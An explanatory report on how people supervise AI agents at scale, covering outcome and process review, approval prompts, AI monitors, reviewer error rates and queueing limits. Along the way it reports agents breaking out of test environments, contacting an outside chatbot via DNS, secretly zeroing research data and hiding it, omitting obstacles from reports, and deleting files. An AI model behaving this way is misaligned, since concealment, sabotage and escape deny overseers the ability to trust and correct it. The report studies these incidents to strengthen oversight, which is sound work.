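# Human supervision of AI agents at high volume: outcome review, sampling, drift detection and reviewer skill

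## What does supervising AI agents at high volume involve?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. It repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result, sometimes for hours with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests, do research and operate office programs. The people who set agents to work stay responsible for the results, so they check plans, allow or refuse actions, read finished work and investigate anything that seems wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

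A person supervising one agent on one task can read everything it produces, but this quickly becomes impractical as the volume grows. Tom's Hardware reported that in May 2026 Claude, the AI company Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. People can't read eight times faster to keep up, so a supervisor at this volume has to decide what to read, when to read it and how closely, and accept that the rest will go unread.

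### An agent at work

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, contains a task that makes a good running example. A login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent opens the files that handle logins, writes out its reasoning about the cause, edits a file and runs the tests. Suppose one test fails. The agent reads the error, edits again and reruns the tests until they pass. Then it submits a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the company's main code.

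The full record of that run is called its trajectory, or transcript. It includes the engineer's request, the agent's messages, its visible reasoning, every tool call (which file it opened, which command it ran) and every result that came back. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. In the login example, the agent's final message that the hole is fixed is part of the trajectory. The outcome is whether the page now rejects an empty password, which someone has to check separately.

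In outcome review, a reviewer judges an agent by its finished result. For the login fix, the reviewer could try an empty password and a missing one, then look in the security log for a record of the blocked attempts. In process review, the reviewer judges the agent by the steps in its trajectory, checking whether it read the login code before editing, whether it ran the tests, and what else it did along the way. An agent might write a good fix but also copy a file of customer passwords to a public website while working, and the fix would still pass outcome review. In process review, a reviewer may mark down a sound result because the agent reached it by an unfamiliar route.

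Anthropic's guide favours grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different settings. Anthropic's advice is for tests of whether an agent can do a task, where a stray action usually does little harm. Mitchell and colleagues are discussing working agents with access to real files and money.

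Process review takes a lot of work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer has to follow the agent's reasoning, the tools it picks, the details it passes to them, its changing plans and its exchanges with other software components, all of which arrive quickly and in large volume. The reasoning may also mislead the overseer, because the text a model writes while working does not always reflect what drove its actions.

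### Where a person can step in

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work. It sorts their supervision into four forms: configuring the agent before giving it a task, planning with it, watching it as it runs, and reviewing afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the study is better evidence of what developers do than of how common each practice is. Some of this supervision happens before the agent acts. In the login example, the engineer might deny the agent any access to customer data before typing the request.

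The next chance to prevent harm is at plan approval, when the engineer accepts, amends or rejects the proposed plan before the agent acts. This can work if the harm is visible in the plan, but the agent may depart from the plan once a test fails or a file turns out to be missing. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experienced developers tend to treat the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent will do.

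An approval prompt comes later and covers less. It lets a person allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. For example, the coding agent might ask to run a command that deletes a folder. A refusal prevents the deletion, but this protection depends entirely on the person reading the prompt. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That gap alone proves little, because most prompts are for routine commands that should be approved, but in the company's own experiment testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

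An AI monitor, which is a model or classifier that reads agent activity, can take over part of this work. It blocks actions that look wrong, or marks an action or trajectory with a flag. How much a person can do about a flag depends on when the monitor reads the activity. For example, Claude Code's auto mode passes each tool call through a classifier before the call runs. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action.

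Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its security tests after Claude models broke into real computer systems during such tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person then has to find out what happened.

OpenAI has used a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' work after the fact. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. A person who responds to an alert cannot prevent the act that caused it, but may still limit the damage, for example by cancelling a password the agent has exposed.

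Reviewing an agent's finished work can prevent harm only if the work has not yet taken effect. A pull request changes nothing for customers until someone merges it, so a reviewer who spots a bad login fix can stop it from reaching them. But the review comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a folder an hour earlier. Software teams have the advantage that their main product goes through a check before it takes effect. An agent that sends emails or makes payments has no such check unless someone builds one, and without it, reviewers can only find harm after it has happened.

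Auditing a sample later can find problems but not prevent them, and it may find them long after they happen. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, rather than just a sample, for break-ins by its models and selected 9.2 million, just under 2%, for closer examination. It found one January incident in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

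In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and concluded that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, having real control over it and intervening in time. Timely intervention depends on the other three, because users need enough knowledge, visibility and control to act while a divergence is still small.

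In the European Commission's edition, *Article 14* of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions without checking them properly. The article sets no minimum accuracy for the overseer and no limit on how much work one person may oversee.

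Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A coding agent comes under Article 14 only if its use puts it in one of these classes.

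### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose agents submit 1,000 pull requests, 20 of which contain a fault, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. These invented figures are enough to define the terms.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 12 (caught) | 8 (missed) | 20 |
| Sound | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain a fault. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, prevalence is 2%. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs shown to a reviewer that they identify. If the reviewer is shown all 20 and identifies 12, the catch rate is 60% and the miss rate is the remaining 40%. A false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer judges faulty. If the reviewer judges 49 of the 980 sound outputs faulty, the false alarm rate is 5%.

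This reviewer gets 943 of the 1,000 decisions right, or 94.3%. Somebody who accepted everything without looking would get 980 right, or 98%, but would catch none of the faults. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure of supervision when faults are rare.

Because faults are rare, only 12 of the 61 rejections, about one in five, point to a real fault. The share of rejections that are correct is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), where p is the prevalence of faults, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. If the agents improve until prevalence falls to 0.2% while the reviewer's catch and false alarm rates stay the same, that share drops to about 2%, or one rejection in 43. The engineers who have to answer those rejections would then have good reason to stop taking them seriously.

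The supervisor sees only the bottom row of the table, because the reviewer's log shows just the totals of 61 rejected and 939 accepted changes. Checking the rejections will separate the 12 real faults from the 49 false alarms, but the 8 missed faults look just like the other accepted changes. A manager who counted only confirmed faults would put prevalence at 1.2% when it is 2%. To learn the catch rate, someone has to determine independently which changes are faulty, for example by having a second person examine some of the accepted work.

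### What supervision is for

Supervision has three purposes: stopping harmful acts, estimating how often faults occur, and correcting the system so that faults do not recur. A review scheme can achieve one of these without achieving another.

A classifier that blocks dangerous commands stops harmful acts, but the number of blocks is a bad estimate of how often agents attempt such acts, because it includes false alarms and leaves out attempts the classifier missed. Blocking a command also doesn't explain why an agent tried it. If the classifier blocks the same deletion forty times in a week, the agents will keep attempting it until a person reads some of the trajectories and finds the cause.

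A random audit has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If reviewers thoroughly examine 50 of the 1,000 pull requests, chosen at random after merging, the share they find faulty gives an unbiased, though rough, estimate of prevalence. But the audit offers little protection, because on average it finds only one of the 20 faulty changes, which is already running, and misses the other 19.

Reading trajectories closely helps most with correction. Anthropic's guide to testing agents says it builds a sense of how agents fail and catches subtle problems that automated checks miss. But the guide also says the practice does not scale, has patchy coverage and rarely produces a clear number. It recommends reading a sample every week and keeping formal studies with trained raters for harder jobs, such as checking whether an AI grader agrees with human experts.

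Correcting a recurring fault in an agent's output can require changing the training that caused it. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Rejecting each piece of code with such a note would not have stopped the behavior. The company discarded three days of training and changed the practice tasks that had taught the model to write the notes.

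A fault may go uncorrected even after it is found. Anthropic also runs automated monitors over those practice tasks to find ones that a model can pass by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

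## What can a reviewer learn from the finished result alone?

A reviewer can learn from the finished result whether the agent delivered what the user asked for, as long as the reviewer has a way to check it. For many tasks that is most of what matters. An engineer who wanted the login page to reject empty passwords can try one in a few seconds. Reading the agent's trajectory would take much longer and might still leave the engineer unsure whether the page works.

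Checking only the finished result can save an enormous amount of reading. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it and generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. One person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all, but software can verify the finished proof without anyone doing so. People still need to confirm that the statement the software checked is the problem mathematicians had in mind, which takes far less work.

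Outcome review also doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log showed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Looking at the cart itself would have shown the error.

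A reviewer can find a fault from the result alone only if the fault leaves some trace there and the reviewer can recognise it, and often one of these conditions is not met.

### Damage outside the result

An agent can do what the user asked and cause harm somewhere the user never looks. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite cases in which coding agents deleted files, and one in which an agent made by the software company Replit erased a database.

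Some side effects are even harder to see. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. An AI monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An answer from another chatbot can look exactly like one the agent worked out itself, so a reviewer who had waited for the finished answer might have found no sign of the outside contact.

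Reviewers can partly deal with this by widening what counts as the outcome. They can compare the state of every file and database the agent could reach before the run with its state afterwards, and check what the agent spent and which messages it sent. These checks catch a deleted folder or an unwanted payment, but copying a confidential file elsewhere leaves the original unchanged, so they miss it unless somebody also recorded the outgoing traffic. Limiting the agent's permissions shortens the list of places to check.

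### Results that pass their tests

In software, the easiest way to review outcomes is to run automated tests. They run in minutes and apply the same checks every time, but they cover only the cases somebody wrote down. An agent could make the login page reject an empty password, pass the test for it, and still accept a request that omits the password field.

*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared test results with what software maintainers would accept. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand could have been merged as they stood. Much of the code worked but had poor test coverage, documentation or formatting.

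For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their changes after feedback, so the study is better evidence of how far to trust a test pass than of how useful the agents could be.

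Those agents are now old. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. The best score in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. That isn't a merge rate for everyday work, since benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that models find difficult, but it suggests that satisfying a maintainer is still much harder than passing the tests.

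Many developers treat a test pass as proof anyway. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, several of whom reviewed test results instead of code because it was much quicker. One argued that developers could treat the source code as "a complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the test cases and those cases captured everything the product's designers wanted. The reasoning is sound, but the condition is very hard to meet, because writing down everything that matters about a program is a large part of the work of building it.

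Passing tests are weaker evidence when the agent also wrote them. If it misunderstood the request, it will probably build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, so a pass will show only that the code matches the agent's interpretation.

### Faults that appear later

Suppose the agent fixes the login page by adding a check to that one page, when it should have put the check in the code that every login route shares. Every test passes. Four months later the company launches a mobile app that uses the shared code, and the app has the same security hole. No test of the login page during the review would have revealed this, because the page worked.

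The evidence on delayed faults is mostly indirect. METR's reviewers objected largely to things that make code hard to change later. One developer in the interviews spent quite a while working out how to make a tiny change, something like a font size, to an agent-written program because they hadn't written the code. Another found that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere.

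None of this shows how often agents' changes fail months after merging. To find out, a company would have to trace later failures back to the changes that caused them and compare the rates for code written by people and by agents. Reading the agent's trajectory during review would help reviewers catch some of these faults, since it could show, for instance, that the agent never opened the shared login code.

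### What the agent leaves out of its report

Reviewers usually see a result together with the agent's summary of what it did, and many rely on the summary to decide where to look. Omissions from the summary are therefore dangerous, because they leave the reviewer without even a false statement to check.

OpenAI reported a problem of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, an agent asked to add up sales from three regional files might find only two and report a total without mentioning the third. The total would be wrong even though the agent had added correctly. OpenAI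 substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

Models have also concealed changes they made deliberately. In an Anthropic experiment that simulated work at an AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to its assigned research. It replaced a set of numbers that research depended on with zeros and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission, but said so. The setting was artificial, so we can't infer how often agents do this in real work. Still, the result suggests that reviewers could find some problems with little effort by asking the agent outright what it changed, skipped or failed to find. The agent may not answer honestly, so a reassuring answer doesn't rule out a problem.

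### Does it help to see the steps?

The obvious remedy for all these failures is to show reviewers how the agent reached its result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work however they liked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct figure. Participants could read the log, but they found it long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

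The second study tested shorter displays. Participants judged whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were correct, with the full log still available. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
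|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

Participants were worst at catching wrong answers when they saw the flowchart, which emphasized the steps most. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". When a list of steps looks sensible, a reviewer can miss the one that the agent carried out badly.

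These figures are weak evidence. Each display was used with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. Participants using the specification also took longest and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The specification may have worked partly because it made people read more.

The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary log for four answers and, for the other four, a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the log. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary log and 37 of 48 with the new display, which is practically no difference. With the new display, they took less time to identify a wrong answer, an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident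 when they accepted one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

The extra confidence may have come from the check marks. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if the log was wrong. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate loss of accuracy or a large gain. Because participants could use the web freely, many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

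Trajectories are still useful. Participants used the steps to find real errors, and struggled when a display cut them off from that context. They ran into trouble when they checked only whether the process was plausible. A reviewer with a specific question, such as where the youth price came from, can use the trajectory to answer it.

### The shortcuts developers take

Working developers also accept work that looks plausible instead of checking it. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, most with at least seven years of programming experience. Besides relying on tests, the developers took three other shortcuts when reviewing finished work.

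Some participants treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. One read the plan and looked at the end product, and didn't care what happened in between. Others skimmed function names or the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. Some trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, which is a form of automation bias. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when their answers agreed.

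The researchers disagreed at first about whether to call these habits risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and settled on calling them imperfect but necessary. That seems fair for the small tasks these developers mostly delegated, where mistakes are fairly easy to spot. It is harder to accept for an agent that works for hours. The most worrying habit is trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas, because people rely on it most when they are least able to tell that it is wrong.

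Not everyone worked this way. One participant read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on their knowledge of how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on demonstration prototypes, where the design hardly mattered.

### Results that depend on a judgement call

The results discussed so far have been right or wrong, at least in principle, but much expert work also involves choices with more than one defensible answer. People usually assume that the expert still makes those choices while the agent does the labour. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) examines that assumption.

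*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what, analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative. Each participant worked with Claude Code for about an hour, estimated the effect of an advisory programme on farms' productivity, and recommended whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a gain of about 3–4%.

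On the way to a final recommendation, participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two reasonable options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) gives the example of choosing between crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar spent. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden prompt told the agent to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants didn't know about the coin flips or the prompt.

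Participants chose the agent's option on the analytical decisions 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Already having a view did little to stop them from following the agent. Those who had taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the agent could still influence the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. Its leans on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating.

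Participants could mostly say afterwards what they had decided, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The 86% comes from comparing agents with opposite leans and is not an error rate. Both options were defensible, so a participant who followed the agent made no mistake, and someone with no strong preference loses little by accepting a suggestion. A comparison with people working without AI is much more favorable to the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

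That combination makes the trial awkward for outcome review. Someone comparing the finished reports would rightly prefer the ones written with the agent, but would see no sign that a coin flip had settled the main choices. The person who worked with the agent couldn't reliably tell either. If many teams use the same model and it leans the same way each time, their matching conclusions will look like independent confirmation.

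The trial used one task and a made-up client, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent instructed to argue for one side may also push harder than an ordinary one. Despite these limits, Pistillo and colleagues reasonably take the trial as a warning that a person's formal approval doesn't guarantee that the person made the decision.

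### When the result is enough

Outcome review is enough when the reviewer can check the result against something the agent didn't supply, the check covers what the user cares about, and the agent could not have done serious damage elsewhere. A machine-checked proof meets these conditions if the agents worked in a closed environment. So does a prototype that nobody will build on, because its faults do little harm. The login fix comes close if the engineer writes the tests and the agent has no access to customer data, although the review could still miss a fault that appears only when the software changes.

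Reviewers need to read the agent's trajectory when the agent had wide permissions, or when the result depends on things it doesn't show, such as which sources the agent used and what it failed to find. They also need to read it after finding a fault, to learn what caused it. At high volume, AI monitors have to do most of this reading, and people do better when they answer a few specific questions than when they judge whether the steps seem sensible overall.

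Judgement calls, and any work where the trajectory may mislead, need a check by someone or something that hasn't followed the agent's reasoning. A second analyst could start from the raw data without seeing the first report. The person working with the agent could write down their own choices before asking for its view. The trial suggests that many would still switch to the agent's view, but the note would make the switch visible.

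A second check adds less when it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose 20 changes are faulty and each of two checks misses 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given fault 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and about three faults will get through. If both checks miss the same faults, eight will get through, as many as with one check. Two agents built on the same model, or a reviewer who has just read the agent's explanation, may be much closer to the second case.

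## How many agents can one person keep up with?

Every check takes time, which limits how many agents one person can supervise. Reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors as a long session goes on. The calculations here assume that reviewers stay equally alert all day, so the true limits are lower.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one operator can control at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without the operator, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to check the robot and set it going again.

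While one robot works unattended, the operator can attend to others. The number they can fit in is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first robot back gives the formula, which works for AI agents too:

number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each coding agent works unattended for 30 minutes, and a person needs 5 minutes to review the result and assign the next task. The person can then supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents. They review the first agent's work from 9:00 to 9:05 and get through the other six by 9:35, just as the first agent finishes again. With an eighth agent, finished work would always be waiting for review. Supervising seven leaves no time for meetings, email or lunch. A person who can spend only half the day reviewing can keep up with three.

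Letting agents work for longer raises the number one person can supervise only if review time grows more slowly than working time. Agents have been working for longer: in 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Code had gone from about 10 actions between human inputs to about 20 within six months. If agents worked for 60 minutes and reviews still took 5, one person could supervise 13. But an hour's work usually contains more to check than half an hour's. If the review takes 10 minutes, the number is back to seven. If it takes 15, perhaps because the reviewer has to work out how later changes depend on earlier ones, the number drops to five.

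The number of agents one person can keep up with therefore depends on how much review each hour of agent work requires. Longer runs help a lot when the check takes the same time however long the agent worked, as when an engineer tries an empty password on the login page. They help much less when somebody has to read all the code. A supervisor could still keep every review at 5 minutes and run 13 agents, but each hour of work would then get half the scrutiny.

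Both times also vary from person to person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. A single company-wide number of agents per person would probably be too high for some employees and too low for others.

### When agents have to wait

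The fan-out formula assumes that agents finish at regular intervals. In practice, three may finish at once and then none for twenty minutes, and the reviewer can't use the quiet time to review work that hasn't arrived. So queues form even when the reviewer has enough time on average.

The simplest queue model assumes that work arrives at random, that reviews vary randomly in length, and that one person does them in order. The average time from submitting a piece of work to completing its review is then:

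average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in reviews per hour. The results below are for someone who averages ten minutes per review, which gives a capacity of six reviews an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Average time to a completed review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |

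Going from 4 arrivals an hour to 5.5 quadruples the delay, although the reviewer still has a little time to spare. At 7 an hour the queue keeps growing, and about eight pieces of work are left over at the end of an eight-hour day.

This model suits agents that submit a pull request and move on to another task. Agents that stop and wait can't overwhelm a reviewer in the same way, because they submit nothing new while waiting, but they still lose time. If the seven agents in the earlier example have the same kind of random variation, the supervisor completes about 9.8 reviews an hour instead of 12 and has nothing to review for almost a fifth of the day. Even so, each agent gets its five-minute review back after 13 minutes on average.

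Drones may also have to wait because their operator doesn't notice that they need attention. In a 2008 paper on how many drones one operator can control, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added three kinds of waiting to the fan-out calculation: waiting while the operator reorients when switching between drones, waiting in a queue, and waiting because the operator has lost track of the situation. In their simulation, these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and losing track caused most of the delay. The predicted number fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions.

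A 67% cut would reduce seven agents to two. The percentage need not be the same for coding agents, which usually send a message when they need something. But messages help less when they all look equally urgent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer who found that agents ask for help with minor problems as urgently as with serious ones. The engineer has to open each request to see how serious it is, which adds to the interaction time.

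### Review times in software teams

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98% more changes and took 91% longer to review them. The queue model would produce these figures if the teams had gone from using about a third of their review capacity to about two-thirds. But larger or more difficult changes would also take longer to review, so the figures don't show that queueing was the cause.

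Faros's March 2026 figures are more dramatic. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the company tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as the teams moved from low to high AI use. The median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and the average time before a review started roughly doubled. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better than the rest.

Faros also found that merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani, a software engineer, thinks nobody chose this and that code began to merge unread because reviewers couldn't keep pace. That is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret. The same teams were merging considerably more changes overall, so if 31.3% is the increase in the number of unreviewed changes, those changes may have become a smaller share of the total. Some teams may also have decided that certain small changes didn't need a reviewer. Osmani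 warns that Faros has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic has an interest too, since it sells agents, but its records show in more detail what happens to people's time. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Pistillo and colleagues report a similar ratio at OpenAI's research organisation, with 5.7 agent workdays per human workday in November. Neither ratio shows how much of the agents' work anyone checked.

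Claude sessions at Anthropic spent about 80% of their elapsed time waiting for human input, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Pistillo and colleagues see this as a bottleneck that will push companies to hand more of the reviewing to AI. Suppose an agent works on a task for two hours and waits for eight. Doubling the agent's speed would save one hour, while halving the wait would save four. As agents get faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time, so a company gains more by removing the person.

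But elapsed time presumably includes nights and weekends. If an agent works from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. and then asks a question that the engineer answers at 9 the next morning, it has been idle for 16 of the 20 hours, or 80%, even though the engineer never kept it waiting during working hours. The figure therefore doesn't measure how overloaded employees are during the day.

It is also unclear how much idle agents matter. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent probably costs very little, and when several are waiting, a person who finishes one review can start another immediately. Idle agents are a bigger problem when the work is urgent, or when the wait is so long that the reviewer forgets what the task was.

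Employees have responded by spending more of their Claude sessions on managing agents. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, says this "meta-work" includes writing standing instructions, building dashboards and arranging for agents to check one another. It rose from about 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, though these figures don't measure its share of working hours. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, which can leave less time to review code.

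The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein, it would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Actual review time could be shorter, because much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, or longer, because checking code usually takes much longer than reading the same number of words.

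So far, the code that Anthropic's agents write seems to hold up about as well as code written by hand. 华尔街见闻 reports on a comparison of agent-written and hand-written code by the same employee, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, which found no statistically significant difference in how much was deleted or reverted within 90 days. This design rules out the explanation that agents got easier projects or better engineers. But it counts only problems that somebody noticed within those 90 days, so it would miss a login fix that fails when a mobile app launches in the fourth month. Engineers' code commits also rose fivefold in six months, so the same failure rate would mean five times as many failures.

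In Faros's data, by contrast, incidents per merged change rose 242.7% as AI use grew. Both results may be right. Anthropic compared code within one company, whose engineers know its agents unusually well, while Faros followed thousands of teams over a period when other things were changing too.

### Slow the agents, add reviewers or review less

A company whose reviewers can't keep up has three options. The first is to slow the agents down. In the queue example, cutting arrivals from 5.5 to 4 an hour reduces the average delay from two hours to 30 minutes, but it also reduces the agents' output by 27%. That seems worthwhile for agents that send payments or change customers' data. Companies racing to release a product will be more reluctant to do it.

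If a second, equally fast reviewer shares the queue, the average time to a completed review falls from two hours to about 13 minutes, because either person can take the next piece of work. But a second reviewer who doesn't know the code will take longer, or will miss things that a colleague who knows it would have noticed.

The extra reviewer may also be an AI model. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort batches of incoming pull requests before he looks at them. He cites GitHub's report that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. AI review saves time only if people don't have to redo it.

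The third option is to review less, either by skipping some of the work or by spending less time on each piece. Skipping can be reasonable when somebody has deliberately chosen which work needs no review. Reviewers can more easily slip into spending less time on each piece without anyone deciding that they should. If a reviewer who receives 5.5 pieces an hour cuts the average review from 10 minutes to 7.5, capacity rises from six an hour to eight, and the average delay drops from two hours to 24 minutes. A chart of review times would show a large improvement, even though each piece got less of the reviewer's time.

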